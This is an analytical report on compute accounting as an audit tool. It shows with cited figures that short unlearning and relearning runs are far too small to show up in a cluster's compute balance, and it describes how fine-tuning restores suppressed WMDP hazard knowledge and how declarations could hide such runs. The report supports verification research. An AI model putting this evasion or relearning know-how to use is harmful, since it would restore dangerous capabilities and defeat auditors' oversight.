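# Why small fine-tuning runs escape detection by compute accounting

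## What is being checked, and what compute accounting means

Compute accounting is a way to check how an AI developer has used its chips. An outside party estimates how much computing power the developer had over some period, estimates how much its declared projects needed, and looks for an explanation of the difference. Researchers proposed it to catch large, secret training projects. It is much less effective at catching the short training runs that remove a piece of knowledge from a finished model or restore it, because those runs use less computing power than the margin of error in the estimates.

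Developers have reasons to want some knowledge out of their models. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* points out that virology that helps a scientist create a vaccine can also help someone design a pathogen. The usual safeguards (training the model to refuse, screening its inputs and outputs) leave the knowledge in the model, and a determined attacker may still reach it. Some developers therefore say they have dealt with the knowledge itself. OpenAI wrote in its documentation for an open-weights model, one that anyone can download, that it had filtered harmful content out of the training data, particularly hazardous biosecurity knowledge. Fortune (2025) quoted that passage beside the researcher Stella Biderman's remark, "who knows if they do it", about such filtering at private AI companies.

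A developer can also remove knowledge after training, with a short extra run. Suppose a developer does this and gives an auditor (a regulator, a hired firm or a treaty inspector) what it says is a list of every training run that went into the released model. The auditor has to decide whether to believe the list. The removal run may not have taken place as described, or the developer may have left out a later run that restored the knowledge.

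Testing the model is not enough, because when it fails to answer, an evaluator cannot easily tell whether it lacks the ability or the test was too weak to elicit it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses this difficulty at length. A test also covers only the copy that the auditor has. A developer could submit a copy with the knowledge removed and keep another with it restored. The same paper lists as an open question how anyone would verify that the version under evaluation is the version in use. These limits explain the interest in the developer's records. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2025) counts audit protocols among the essential components of effective knowledge removal.

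### Training, unlearning and relearning

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer feeds the model text, measures how badly it predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word), and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The long first stage, on general text, is called pretraining. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Later stages can also be large. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, then spent about four weeks on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with about 10,500 GPUs. This report is about fine-tuning runs that are tiny by comparison.

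An unlearning run is a short training run meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formulation. The developer divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which is everything else. Ideally, the model then behaves as if it had trained only on the retain set. Retraining from scratch would achieve this but is prohibitively expensive, so developers approximate it. One common method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse on the forget set, changing the weights to worsen the model's predictions there, often with a second term to preserve performance on the retain set. Another method trains the model on random answers.

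*LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) distinguishes removing the influence of certain documents from the broader task of removing a concept or an ability, and uses "unlearning" only for the broader task. A claim to have removed hazardous biology is of the broader kind.

A relearning run is a short training run that restores knowledge a model has unlearned. Xu and colleagues tried this on Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights, using scientific abstracts and computer code as the material to forget. Accuracy on the forget set started at 78.9%. Gradient ascent, with a penalty for drifting from the original model on retained text, lowered it to between 66.2% and 71.0%, depending on the size of the training steps. One pass of fine-tuning over the forget set brought it back to roughly 77%. Relearning also worked with related or even unrelated text, though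 more slowly. It failed in some experiments, mostly where repeated unlearning had also badly damaged the model's general abilities, and Xu and colleagues found one case of targeted forgetting that appeared permanent. Anthropic likewise reports that, in its own tests, unlearning after training only suppressed the knowledge, and a little fine-tuning restored it.

An auditor can accept everything the developer says about the unlearning run and still know little about the model now in use, unless the developer's list of training runs is also complete.

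Many of these runs use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It leaves the model's own weights fixed, adds a pair of thin matrices to each layer, and trains only those. An 8,192 by 8,192 weight matrix holds about 67 million numbers, while an added pair of matrices of width 16 holds about 262,000. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, *LoRA* reports up to 10,000 times fewer numbers to train and a third of the memory use. This makes it possible to fine-tune a large model on a handful of chips. Ataee and Triantafillou used LoRA for their unlearning experiments.

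The other possible fault in the list, a run that did not happen as described, is a realistic concern. Users of a released model ordinarily cannot confirm that the declared recipe produced it, because the same calculation gives slightly different results on different hardware. *OPEN-1B* (2026) notes that this leaves room for undisclosed data and backdoors. *ReplayAudit* (2026) tested the problem on a small scale by fine-tuning a seven-billion-parameter model with LoRA for 100 steps and planting two false reports about the training and one skipped weight update. Its audit used records sealed during training and rejected the run after repeating 34 of the steps. Adding up chip hours would not have helped, because a run with one update missing takes practically the same chip time as a complete one.

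### FLOP, GPU-hours and utilization

Compute accounting uses two units, FLOP and GPU-hours, and no fixed rate converts one into the other. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single multiplication or addition. Training a model takes roughly six FLOP per weight per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how the weights should change. LoRA avoids about two of the six because most weights stay fixed, so it reduces arithmetic far less than it reduces memory use. A GPU-hour is one AI chip allocated for one hour, whether or not it is busy. Cloud companies bill in GPU-hours, while regulators have tended to set their thresholds in FLOP.

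Beam shows how large the gap can be between the computation a training run needs and the computation its chips could do. The model uses 23.4 billion of its weights per token and was pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens, so by the rule of six it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run took 3.2 million GPU-hours, in which the chips could have done nearly eight times as much computation at the peak speed Reflection assumes for them. The gap arose without anyone hiding anything, because chips wait for data and for one another. *Beam Model Technical Report* also records 103 recoveries from interruptions and 1.7 days in which the cluster served other purposes.

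Model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into operations the model strictly needs, reflects part of this loss. Beam's MFU was 21% in steady pretraining and 18% when Reflection included the slow stretches after restarts. It was 7.7% in a later stage with very long texts.

Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chip performs, including repeats. Repeats are routine because engineers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) reports that doing this throughout a model adds 30–40% to computing time, and describes a selective version with which a trillion-parameter model reached an MFU of 56.3% and an HFU of 57.0%. An auditor has to distinguish the two measures because a power meter responds to everything the chip does, whereas a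 total calculated from a run's declared model size and amount of text includes only the operations the model needed.

### Two meanings of compute accounting

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for AI regulation, uses "compute accounting" to mean estimating how much compute a customer consumes on a particular cluster. The cloud company can calculate this from billing data, by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the hours of access and an assumed utilization, or estimate it from measurements such as operation counts, memory traffic and power draw. The result is an upper limit on any single job, since the customer may have split the total among many. That suits the study's purpose, which was to check whether a customer could have passed a reporting threshold, such as the 10²⁶ operations in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump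 revoked in 2025. An upper limit can rule out an enormous training run, but it cannot rule out a tiny one by a customer with thousands of chips.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, mean something more demanding. They set "sources of compute" against "uses of compute" and ask whether the declared uses account for a high enough fraction of the total. What remains is the compute balance:

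compute balance = available compute − declared compute

This is the sense that matters for a list of training runs. The reasoning goes back at least to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which proposed ruling out a forbidden run partly by proving which other runs took place. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a data centre that keeps a registry of what its chips have done, lets others verify it, and then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. The argument works only if the leftover chip-hours, including the margin of error, are fewer than the smallest rule-breaking run would need.

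Neither side of the subtraction is a direct reading. Baker and colleagues offer three ways to estimate them. In the simplest, the auditor counts the hours in which chips were active, and then works out how many of those hours the declared runs should have taken had the developer run them efficiently:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per hour × MFU)

The auditor could instead estimate the operations performed from the chips' power draw, and limit how many repeats the developer may claim. Or the auditor could check that power use and data traffic over time resemble what the declared run should produce. All three methods involve judgement about utilization, which according to Baker and colleagues can range from below 1% to around 90%.

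The balance is mainly a check for undeclared compute, such as an unlisted relearning run. It is much less useful for detecting a declared unlearning run that never took place. Baker and colleagues treat false declarations as a separate problem and would look for them by other means, such as rerunning parts of the declared work. The two faults can also cancel in a plain sum. If a developer lists a four-GPU-hour unlearning run that did not happen and omits a four-GPU-hour relearning run that did, the declared total is still correct.

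### The scale it was built for

Baker and colleagues study only large-scale compute, which they define as thousands of high-end AI chips working for multiple months. On a low reading, 2,000 chips for two months, the smallest activity within their scope takes 2.9 million GPU-hours. Their scope would include verifying that 90% of a frontier model's training data obeys some rule, but not necessarily that all of it does, because a small amount of compute would be enough to break the rule. A relearning run is a violation that also needs only a small amount of compute.

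Baker and colleagues had two reasons for limiting checks to large-scale uses. Checks on small uses would have to cover minor clusters and even consumer hardware, which they regard as an intrusion worth avoiding. Such checks would also need more precise methods, because verification usually relies on sampling and approximation, which may not separate a small violation from statistical noise. They think that security features inside the chips, or devices that intercept the data passing between them, might support rules on small-scale use of a frontier model. But those tools would expose the code and data themselves, and what they can detect does not depend on whether the hours add up. *Governing Through the Cloud* similarly calls compute accounting feasible for large-scale pretraining and large-scale use of models, and would ignore the vast majority of jobs on a provider's machines. The designers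 of compute accounting intended it for workloads much larger than a single fine-tuning run.

For example, a developer with 100,000 GPUs has 100,000 × 90 × 24, or 216 million, GPU-hours available over a 90-day audit period. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that reaching 10²⁶ operations in the same 90 days would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a somewhat smaller cluster. Beam's pretraining and main reinforcement learning campaign together would use about a twentieth of the example developer's available compute. One LoRA fine-tune of a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 3.8 GPU-hours, or one part in 57 million. The example also favors the auditor, because it assumes the auditor knows of every chip and has records for all of them.

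## How much compute unlearning and relearning runs use

Published unlearning and relearning runs usually take between a few seconds and about an hour on a handful of chips. A short formula gives a good estimate of their compute using only the number of weights, or parameters, in the model and the amount of text they process.

### From tokens to GPU-hours

For ordinary training, the rule of six FLOP per weight per token gives:

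training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Five passes over a document use five times as much compute as one. For a model such as Beam, the compute estimate includes only the weights the model uses on each token.

*SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes an 800-GPU cluster in Japan and gives figures we can use to check the rule. On 256 Nvidia H100 chips, a model with 175 billion parameters trained at 708 tokens per second per chip. The rule gives 743 trillion FLOP per second per chip, and the paper reports 757 trillion. In two larger set-ups, the rule and the reported rate differ by about 2% and 5%.

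LoRA lowers the multiplier to four. It still has to carry the error signal back from each layer to the one before it, because the small matrices it trains sit throughout the model, but it skips the two FLOP that would work out changes to the frozen weights:

LoRA FLOP ≈ 4 × parameters × tokens

The matrices that LoRA adds are so small that the compute they use is negligible. Unless noted otherwise, the estimates below assume six FLOP per parameter per token, which overstates the compute of a LoRA run by 50%.

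To convert FLOP into chip time, divide by the speed the chip actually sustains:

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × MFU × 3,600)

An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit FLOP per second. At an MFU of 40%, it performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour.

MFU depends on which peak it is measured against. The same chip is twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and Konishi and colleagues use the higher 8-bit peak to report an MFU of 36% to 41%. Against the 16-bit peak, their 757 trillion FLOP per second would be an MFU of 77%. An auditor who takes the MFU from one document and the peak from another can easily be wrong by a factor of two.

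Very short runs also tend to fall well below 40%, because loading a large model onto a chip can take longer than a few dozen training steps, and the chip counts as allocated throughout. The formula is best read as an estimate of the computation a small run needs, since the chip time it occupies can be several times greater.

### Relearning runs

Ataee and Triantafillou tested how easily unlearned knowledge returns by fine-tuning each of their unlearned models on 50 documents from the forget set. The run made five passes with LoRA, four documents at a time, which comes to about 65 training steps. Assume 1,000 tokens per document, which is generous given that their unlearning runs cut texts off at 512 or 768 tokens. The run then processes 250,000 tokens, and for a model with eight billion parameters:

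6 × (8 × 10⁹) × 250,000 = 1.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP

That is half a minute on one H100 at 40% MFU, or 0.008 GPU-hours. With LoRA's multiplier of four it is 20 seconds.

The run was enough to restore much of the knowledge, as measured by WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Relearning raised accuracy by 27 percentage points in the model unlearned with representation misdirection (RMU), a method that scrambles the model's internal activity when it reads text from the forget set. Across the five methods that had changed the model substantially without severely damaging it, the gain ranged from 6 to 30 points. Three other methods had damaged the model so badly that relearning recovered about one point at most. Ataee and Triantafillou chose a mild attack, with a learning rate (the size of each training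 step) at the low end of the usual range, and they expect a stronger one to recover more from every model.

Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, fine-tuned unlearned models with LoRA on 100 examples from the biology part of WMDP and tracked step by step how their accuracy recovered. The original Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8.2 billion parameters, scored 64.8%, and guessing would score 25%.

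| Unlearning method | Before relearning | 10 steps | 25 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 38.9% | 52.4% | 61.0% | 63.8% | 64.5% |
| Gradient difference | 40.7% | 49.8% | 58.2% | 62.1% | 64.1% |
| Representation-based | 42.3% | 48.2% | 55.6% | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| LOCUS (their own) | 37.8% | 40.1% | 44.5% | 51.2% | 58.4% |

After gradient ascent, 25 steps restored 85% of the lost accuracy. LOCUS finds the parts of the model that contribute most to the unwanted ability and edits only those, in directions that should not affect other abilities. Recovery was slower after LOCUS, with 25 steps restoring a quarter of the lost accuracy and 100 steps restoring about three quarters. Two smaller models showed the same pattern.

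The difference in steps is large, but the runs use very little compute. With the paper's default of 16 examples per step, and an assumed 200 tokens per example, 25 steps on Qwen3-8B take about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or ten seconds on an H100. LOCUS made the attacker's run at least four times longer, but 100 steps would still take only about 40 seconds.

Fine-tuning on test-like questions could teach the material afresh instead of recovering it. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) made this less likely by unlearning a whole set of facts, fine-tuning the model on 80% of them, and testing it on the other 20%. They chose the two parts to share as little information as possible. On the computer-security part of WMDP, unlearning with RMU had lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 57.6% to 28.7%. Relearning raised it to 54.6% on questions whose answers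 the run had not covered. With their most resistant unlearning method, accuracy rose only from 25.9% to 31.6%.

Xiao and colleagues also offer a theory of how many steps recovery takes. They break the model's internal activity into directions and rank these by how much activity varies along each one. Ordinary unlearning mostly changes the high-variance directions. If a direction has variance σ², they estimate that T steps of relearning undo a share of the change equal to

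1 − exp(−c σ² T)

where c is a constant. The number of steps needed is thus proportional to 1/σ², and a direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps. A developer could use this to make relearning more expensive. But a hundred times the half-minute run above is 50 minutes on one chip. Xiao and colleagues argue that an attacker's updates along the low-variance directions also partly cancel out, so that extra steps may never complete the recovery. If they are right, the protection comes from that cancellation. The longer run adds very little for an auditor to find.

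Some published relearning runs are longer. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned unlearned models for one pass over different sets of text. Fine-tuning on the forget set alone took about 50 steps. The shortest run with a reported time used only the retain set, and took around 30 minutes for a model with one billion parameters and over an hour for one with 14 billion. The machine had four RTX A6000 workstation cards, so the run on the smaller model used at most about two GPU-hours.

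Their results suggest that an attacker with direct access to the forgotten material can recover more of it with less compute. They measured extraction strength, which is close to 1 when a model can complete a memorized text from a very short opening and 0 when it cannot complete it at all. For a one-billion-parameter model unlearned with RMU, the 50 or so steps on the forget set raised extraction strength from 0.11 to 0.42. A pass over the forget and retain sets together raised it to 0.74. A developer that unlearned something from its own model normally still has the forget set, so it can use the recipes that are most effective and need the least compute.

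### Unlearning runs

Removing knowledge takes somewhat more compute than restoring it, but still very little. Das and Roy timed three unlearning methods on Qwen3-8B using a single A100, an Nvidia chip one generation older than the H100. Gradient ascent took 42.5 minutes, LOCUS took 32.5 and a representation-based method took 18.2, so each run used between 0.3 and 0.7 GPU-hours.

Ataee and Triantafillou report similar times. Each of their main LoRA unlearning runs used 500 batches of four texts, with up to 512 or 768 tokens per text, for a total of at most 1.5 million tokens. For an eight-billion-parameter model at 40% MFU on A100s, the formula gives at most 0.16 GPU-hours. The runs actually took 10 to 15 minutes on a machine with three A100s, which is 0.5 to 0.75 GPU-hours if the job held all three. Part of the gap is probably extra computation, since many unlearning methods also process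 retain text or compare the model with a frozen copy of the original. The rest is likely time the chips spent idle.

Testing the result can take more compute than producing it. Ataee and Triantafillou's analysis of how each run had changed the model took two to three hours per model on the same machine, or six to nine GPU-hours, for all but the largest of their four models. In a serious unlearning project, the evaluations would probably use more compute than the run the developer declares.

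A developer can even remove knowledge without a training run. Chen and colleagues do it by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. Their method runs 400 short sequences through the model to find weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set, then prunes about 3% of the weights in certain layers. Running text through a model without updating its weights takes only two FLOP per parameter per token. Even with 400 sequences from each set, this would take about 15 seconds on an H100 for a 14-billion-parameter model.

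On Qwen2.5-14B, the method lowered accuracy on the computer-security questions from 58.3% to 42.9%, but it also lowered a general knowledge score from 78.8% to 66.8%. It requires only the kind of computation that chips do when a model answers questions, so if the developer describes its removal method as pruning, the auditor should not expect to find a training run.

### The example run

Most of these experiments used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. MLPerf Training, a well-documented set of industry benchmarks, includes a test on something closer to a commercial model. The benchmarks measure how long a computer system takes to train a given model to a fixed level of quality, and this test is a LoRA fine-tune of Llama 2 70B, Meta's open model with 70 billion parameters. Konishi and colleagues ran it on their cluster with different numbers of H100s, and NVIDIA has since published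 a time for its newer GB300 chips in the June 2026 round of results.

| Chips | Time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 28.44 minutes | 3.8 |
| 64 H100s | 4.79 minutes | 5.1 |
| 512 H100s | 1.94 minutes | 16.6 |
| 768 H100s | 1.26 minutes | 16.1 |
| 512 GB300s | 0.4 minutes | 3.4 |

The first row is the example run. The official result from Eos, Nvidia's own H100 system, was almost the same, at 27.93 minutes on eight chips.

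Spreading the job over 768 chips makes it finish 23 times faster but uses four times as many GPU-hours, because the chips spend more of their time exchanging data and the larger set-ups process more examples per step. A developer can therefore use few chips to keep GPU-hours down, or many to finish in little more than a minute. Newer hardware also shortens the run, with 512 GB300s taking about a fifth as long as 512 older chips.

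At 40% MFU, 3.8 GPU-hours is about 5.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. With LoRA, that is enough to process roughly 19 million tokens, far more than the relearning runs above used. If Ataee and Triantafillou's 250,000-token recipe worked equally well on a 70-billion-parameter model, it would take less than five minutes on one H100, a fiftieth of the example run's GPU time. The example run is therefore a generous allowance for relearning, yet it uses only one part in 57 million (1.8 × 10⁻⁸) of the example cluster's compute.

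### Larger models, full fine-tuning and sweeps

A developer might reasonably use more compute than this. The largest models have more than 70 billion parameters, and a developer with plenty of chips doesn't need to save compute by using LoRA.

Training every weight raises the multiplier from four to six, so the example run would grow from 3.8 to 5.7 GPU-hours. Memory is the greater obstacle, because standard methods need around 16 bytes per parameter to hold the weights and the running totals that training keeps alongside them. A model with 70 billion parameters therefore needs 1.1 terabytes, or at least 14 H100s with 80 gigabytes each. That takes two ordinary eight-chip servers instead of the one LoRA needs, though the second server shortens the run proportionally.

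Compute grows in proportion to the number of parameters a model uses per token. With a trillion parameters per token, full fine-tuning on the same amount of text would take about 81 GPU-hours, still less than one part in two million of the example cluster (3.8 × 10⁻⁷).

Unlearning is sensitive to its settings, and a developer may try many of them before finding one that removes the knowledge and leaves everything else intact. A thousand trials at the size of the example run would use 3,800 GPU-hours, which is about 0.002% of the cluster's total, or a little over two minutes of the whole cluster's time. A thousand full fine-tuning runs on the trillion-parameter model would use 81,000 GPU-hours, which is 0.04% of the total, or 49 minutes of the cluster's time.

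A sweep of that size is the worst case for someone trying to hide a relearning run. The published recipes worked without one, and a developer could work out the details on a small model before fine-tuning the large one.

### Removal methods that take much more compute

Some ways of removing knowledge need a great deal of compute. The most thorough is to pretrain a new model on data with the unwanted material filtered out. Filtering changes the compute needed for pretraining only slightly, so the total can be estimated from ordinary pretraining runs. Konishi and colleagues cite 1.08 million GPU-hours for BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model trained on 384 A100s for three and a half months. For a 70-billion-parameter model and two trillion tokens, as many as Meta used for Llama 2, the formula gives 590,000 GPU-hours on H100s at 40% MFU. That is about 155,000 times the example run.

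Two kinds of published figures can make retraining seem to take much less compute than it does. Das and Roy compare their method with "full-parameter retraining" of Qwen3-8B, which they put at about 18.5 hours on one A100. Even at peak speed, that chip could process only around 420 million tokens in that time, whereas developers pretrain such models on trillions. The figure must therefore describe a long fine-tuning run, and the 34-fold reduction they report is relative to that run. MLPerf's pretraining tests have a similar limitation because they stop at a fixed quality target. When Konishi and colleagues ran the GPT-3 test on 256 chips, it took 105 minutes and covered about 1.1 billion tokens, compared with the 300 billion OpenAI used to train the original GPT-3.

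A developer can also use distillation, which means unlearning the material in the usual way and then training a fresh model to imitate the unlearned one. The fresh model learns from the old model's outputs, so knowledge that the old model retains but no longer expresses should mostly not carry over. Each token takes six FLOP per parameter to train the new model and two to generate the old model's outputs. If both models have 70 billion parameters and the developer uses a trillion tokens, the distillation takes about 390,000 GPU-hours. Using fewer tokens would reduce the compute proportionally.

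The table comparing the methods treats an A100-hour and an H100-hour as equal, although Konishi and colleagues expect the newer H100 to do two to three times as much work per hour.

| Method | GPU-hours | Share of the example cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning, 14 billion parameters (estimate) | 0.004 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Representation-based unlearning, 8 billion | 0.3 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Gradient ascent, 8 billion | 0.7 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
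| LoRA fine-tune, 70 billion (the example run) | 3.8 | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Distillation into a new model, 70 billion (estimate) | 390,000 | 0.2% |
| Pretraining, 70 billion (estimate) | 590,000 | 0.3% |
| Pretraining, BLOOM | 1.08 million | 0.5% |
| Pretraining, Beam | 3.2 million | 1.5% |

Compute records could therefore at least contradict a developer's claim to have retrained on filtered data. If the records have no room for several hundred thousand GPU-hours, the retraining did not happen on those chips. This test does not work for a claim to have run gradient ascent for 40 minutes.

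The advantage applies only to the removal. A model that never saw the material should be harder to teach than one that suppresses it, but the teaching run could still be small. Suppose the developer had to train all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of specialist text, equivalent to several thousand books. That run would use about 295 GPU-hours, or 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ of the example cluster's compute. The retraining run before it would have used two thousand times as much.

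## Why a small run disappears in a total

Both estimates in a compute balance contain errors, so the remainder is almost never exactly zero, even when the developer has declared everything. The auditor therefore has to choose a level above which error is an unlikely explanation, and raise an alarm only when the remainder exceeds it. A small undeclared fine-tuning run adds so little to the remainder that it barely changes the chance of an alarm.

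### The detection formula

Suppose the error in the balance follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on zero with standard error σ. About two thirds of honest balances then fall within one σ of zero. The auditor sets the alarm at z × σ, where z determines how often an honest developer sets it off. A false-alarm rate of 5% requires z = 1.645.

An undeclared run of size m raises the expected remainder from zero to m and leaves the scatter unchanged. The alarm then goes off with probability

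detection probability = Φ(m/σ − z)

where Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point x standard errors above its centre. With no undeclared run, m is zero and the formula returns the false-alarm rate of 5%. For a detection probability of 95%, m/σ − z must itself equal 1.645, which gives

m = (1.645 + 1.645) × σ ≈ 3.3σ

The example cluster has 216 million GPU-hours, so a 1% standard error is 2.16 million GPU-hours. The smallest undeclared run the auditor would catch 95% of the time is therefore about 7.1 million GPU-hours, more than twice what Beam's pretraining took. A developer could repeat the example run almost 1.9 million times before reaching that size. A single run raises the probability of an alarm from 5% to about 5.00002%.

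| Undeclared run | GPU-hours | Detection at 1% error | Detection at 0.1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example run | 3.8 | 5% | 5% |
| A thousand full fine-tunes, one trillion parameters | 81,000 | 5.4% | 10% |
| Pretraining, 70 billion parameters (estimate) | 590,000 | 8.5% | 86% |
| Pretraining, BLOOM | 1.08 million | 13% | over 99.9% |
| Pretraining, Beam | 3.2 million | 44% | over 99.9% |

At 1% error, even the pretraining of a 70-billion-parameter model would usually go undetected. An auditor of this cluster would need an error below 0.1% to use a total to check a developer's claim that it retrained such a model on filtered data. The absolute error also grows with the size of the cluster, so the developers with the most chips can hide the largest runs.

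Lowering the alarm level does not help. If the auditor sets z to zero, half of all honest audits end in an alarm, and the example run raises the probability of an alarm by less than one in a million. Only a smaller σ would help. To catch the example run 95% of the time with 5% false alarms, σ would have to be about 1.2 GPU-hours, a relative error of 5 × 10⁻⁹. Spread evenly over the cluster, that is 0.04 seconds per chip in 90 days.

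Both sides of the subtraction contribute to σ. If their errors are independent, the squares add:

σ² = σ²(available) + σ²(declared)

With a 1% error on each side, the balance has an error of 1.4%, and the smallest run the auditor can reliably catch rises to 10 million GPU-hours. Counting the available hours perfectly would still leave the 1% error on the other side.

### Where the error comes from

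An error of 1% is optimistic for a real cluster. Counting chip-hours is the easier part of the estimate. Baker and colleagues expect many methods to work, and suggest electricity meters on each server's power supply, backed by cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Measuring how much computation the chips did in those hours is much harder, because utilization varies widely between workloads and no simple measurement gives it directly.

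The simplest of these methods depends on the MFU that the auditor assumes for the declared runs. Suppose the example cluster was busy throughout, the declared runs achieved an MFU of 40%, and the auditor assumed 41%. The auditor would calculate that the same work should have taken 40/41 of the time, so 5.3 million GPU-hours would appear to be missing. If the auditor assumed 39%, the developer could use 5.4 million GPU-hours for undeclared work and the declared runs would still appear to account for all of the cluster's time. An error of one percentage point in either direction equals the GPU-hours of about 1.4 million example runs.

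Baker and colleagues would have the auditor err towards assuming a high model FLOP utilization (MFU), so that a developer cannot gain hidden time by being more efficient than expected. However, this can make an honest developer's ordinary inefficiency look like missing compute. Beam, for example, had an MFU of 21% in steady pretraining, but restarts lowered its average to 18%. An auditor who assumed 21% would have found a seventh of the hours unexplained. Baker and colleagues propose basing the assumption on the best MFU that developers achieve in practice, and giving developers technical help to reach it. They also mention modelling the workload in detail, but accept that significant error may remain.

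A second method is to infer the number of operations from the chips' power draw:

operations = ∫ power(t) × operations per joule(t) dt

The second factor is the problem because it changes with the work and the conditions. When a chip's clock runs faster, its speed rises in proportion, but its power use rises more. Moving data to and from memory also takes power, and some power leaks away whatever the chip is doing. The energy for one operation depends on the number format and, to a lesser extent, on the numbers themselves. Wear and cooling also affect it. Baker and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, in which throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day. On the example cluster, that is equivalent to 2.2 to 4.3 million GPU-hours. An auditor could model much of such a regular cycle, but the remaining error would have to be roughly two million times smaller than 1% to reveal the example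 run.

Power draw also reflects the operations that a chip repeats to save memory. Repeating the whole prediction step adds two FLOP per parameter per token to the usual six, so an auditor who allows for this accepts eight measured FLOP for every six declared. A developer that stores its intermediate results instead needs only six, so it can use the other two, a quarter of the measured operations, for something else. Forbidding repeats would make training considerably less efficient and would clash with the first method, which assumes that the developer trains as efficiently as possible. Baker and colleagues note that the power method suits chips answering users' requests, since these chips normally don't repeat operations.

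Power readings are also ambiguous, because the same reading can fit different amounts of work depending on the job. Baker and colleagues give an example with two servers. The first server's power draw fits either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and the second's fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. A developer that did 200 units of B on the first and 200 of A on the second could declare 100 of A on the first and 100 of B on the second, concealing half of its work. Baker and colleagues would counter this by rejecting any declaration that assigns jobs so inefficiently.

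The third method counts the chip-hours whose power use and data traffic match what a declared run should produce. The auditor might learn the expected pattern by running the same work on trusted hardware. A 1% error in matching would misclassify 2.2 million of the example cluster's GPU-hours. A developer may also be able to fit a declared run into fewer chip-hours while keeping its expected pattern, though Baker and colleagues leave open how feasible that is. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify work from power use and similar outside measurements when a state is trying to evade the check. Temporary access to the code might make it feasible, since the auditor could then collect correctly labelled examples.

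### Two estimates of the same run

Experts on how regulators could use compute estimates allow for errors much larger than 1%. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) advised the European Commission's Joint Research Centre on the EU AI Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. They describe two standard ways to estimate training compute. One uses chip time and utilization, which they put at 20% to 60% for language models, and the other uses the rule of six.

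The rule of six leaves out some of the work that long texts require. For Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple rule with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation. They reasonably call the difference of about 6% small, but it amounts to 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 480,000 example runs. It arises within a single declared run, even though Meta has published the number of parameters and training tokens.

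The two standard estimates can differ by more, up to a factor of two when some of the inputs are guesses. Erben and colleagues suggest that a regulator compare them and treat an implausible gap, such as more than tenfold, as evidence of non-compliance. The regulator could also look for conflicts with other information the developer has disclosed. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the normal twofold difference makes it harder to attribute a gap to fraud, and that comparing a developer's own figures would not detect fraudulent reporting. A check with a tenfold tolerance may be enough to find a developer that has grossly understated the size of a frontier model, but it would not show whether the developer fine-tuned that model for half an hour afterwards.

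Two of their other recommendations would widen the gap between a declared total and a cluster's total. They would count only the training that contributes to the final model's weights, which leaves out discarded experiments that can use a great deal of compute. They would also let developers of very large models report average utilization and total running time instead of logs for every chip. They argue that individual logs are unwieldy because some piece of hardware in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs fails about every 30 minutes. At that rate, the cluster would have 4,320 failures over the 90 days of the example. If one of them leaves an eight-chip server idle for half an hour, the loss is 4 GPU-hours, slightly more than the example run uses.

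### The same limit in nuclear accounting

Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. At a reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium, its inspectors draw up a balance much like the compute balance. They call the remainder "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

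MUF = (starting inventory + additions − removals) − ending inventory

The US Department of Energy (DOE) explains the formula by saying that MUF should be zero at sites where inspectors can count the material as separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, and that any other result calls for an investigation. At sites that handle material in bulk, as liquid or powder, measurement error makes some MUF normal. Estimating a cluster's total compute resembles the bulk case.

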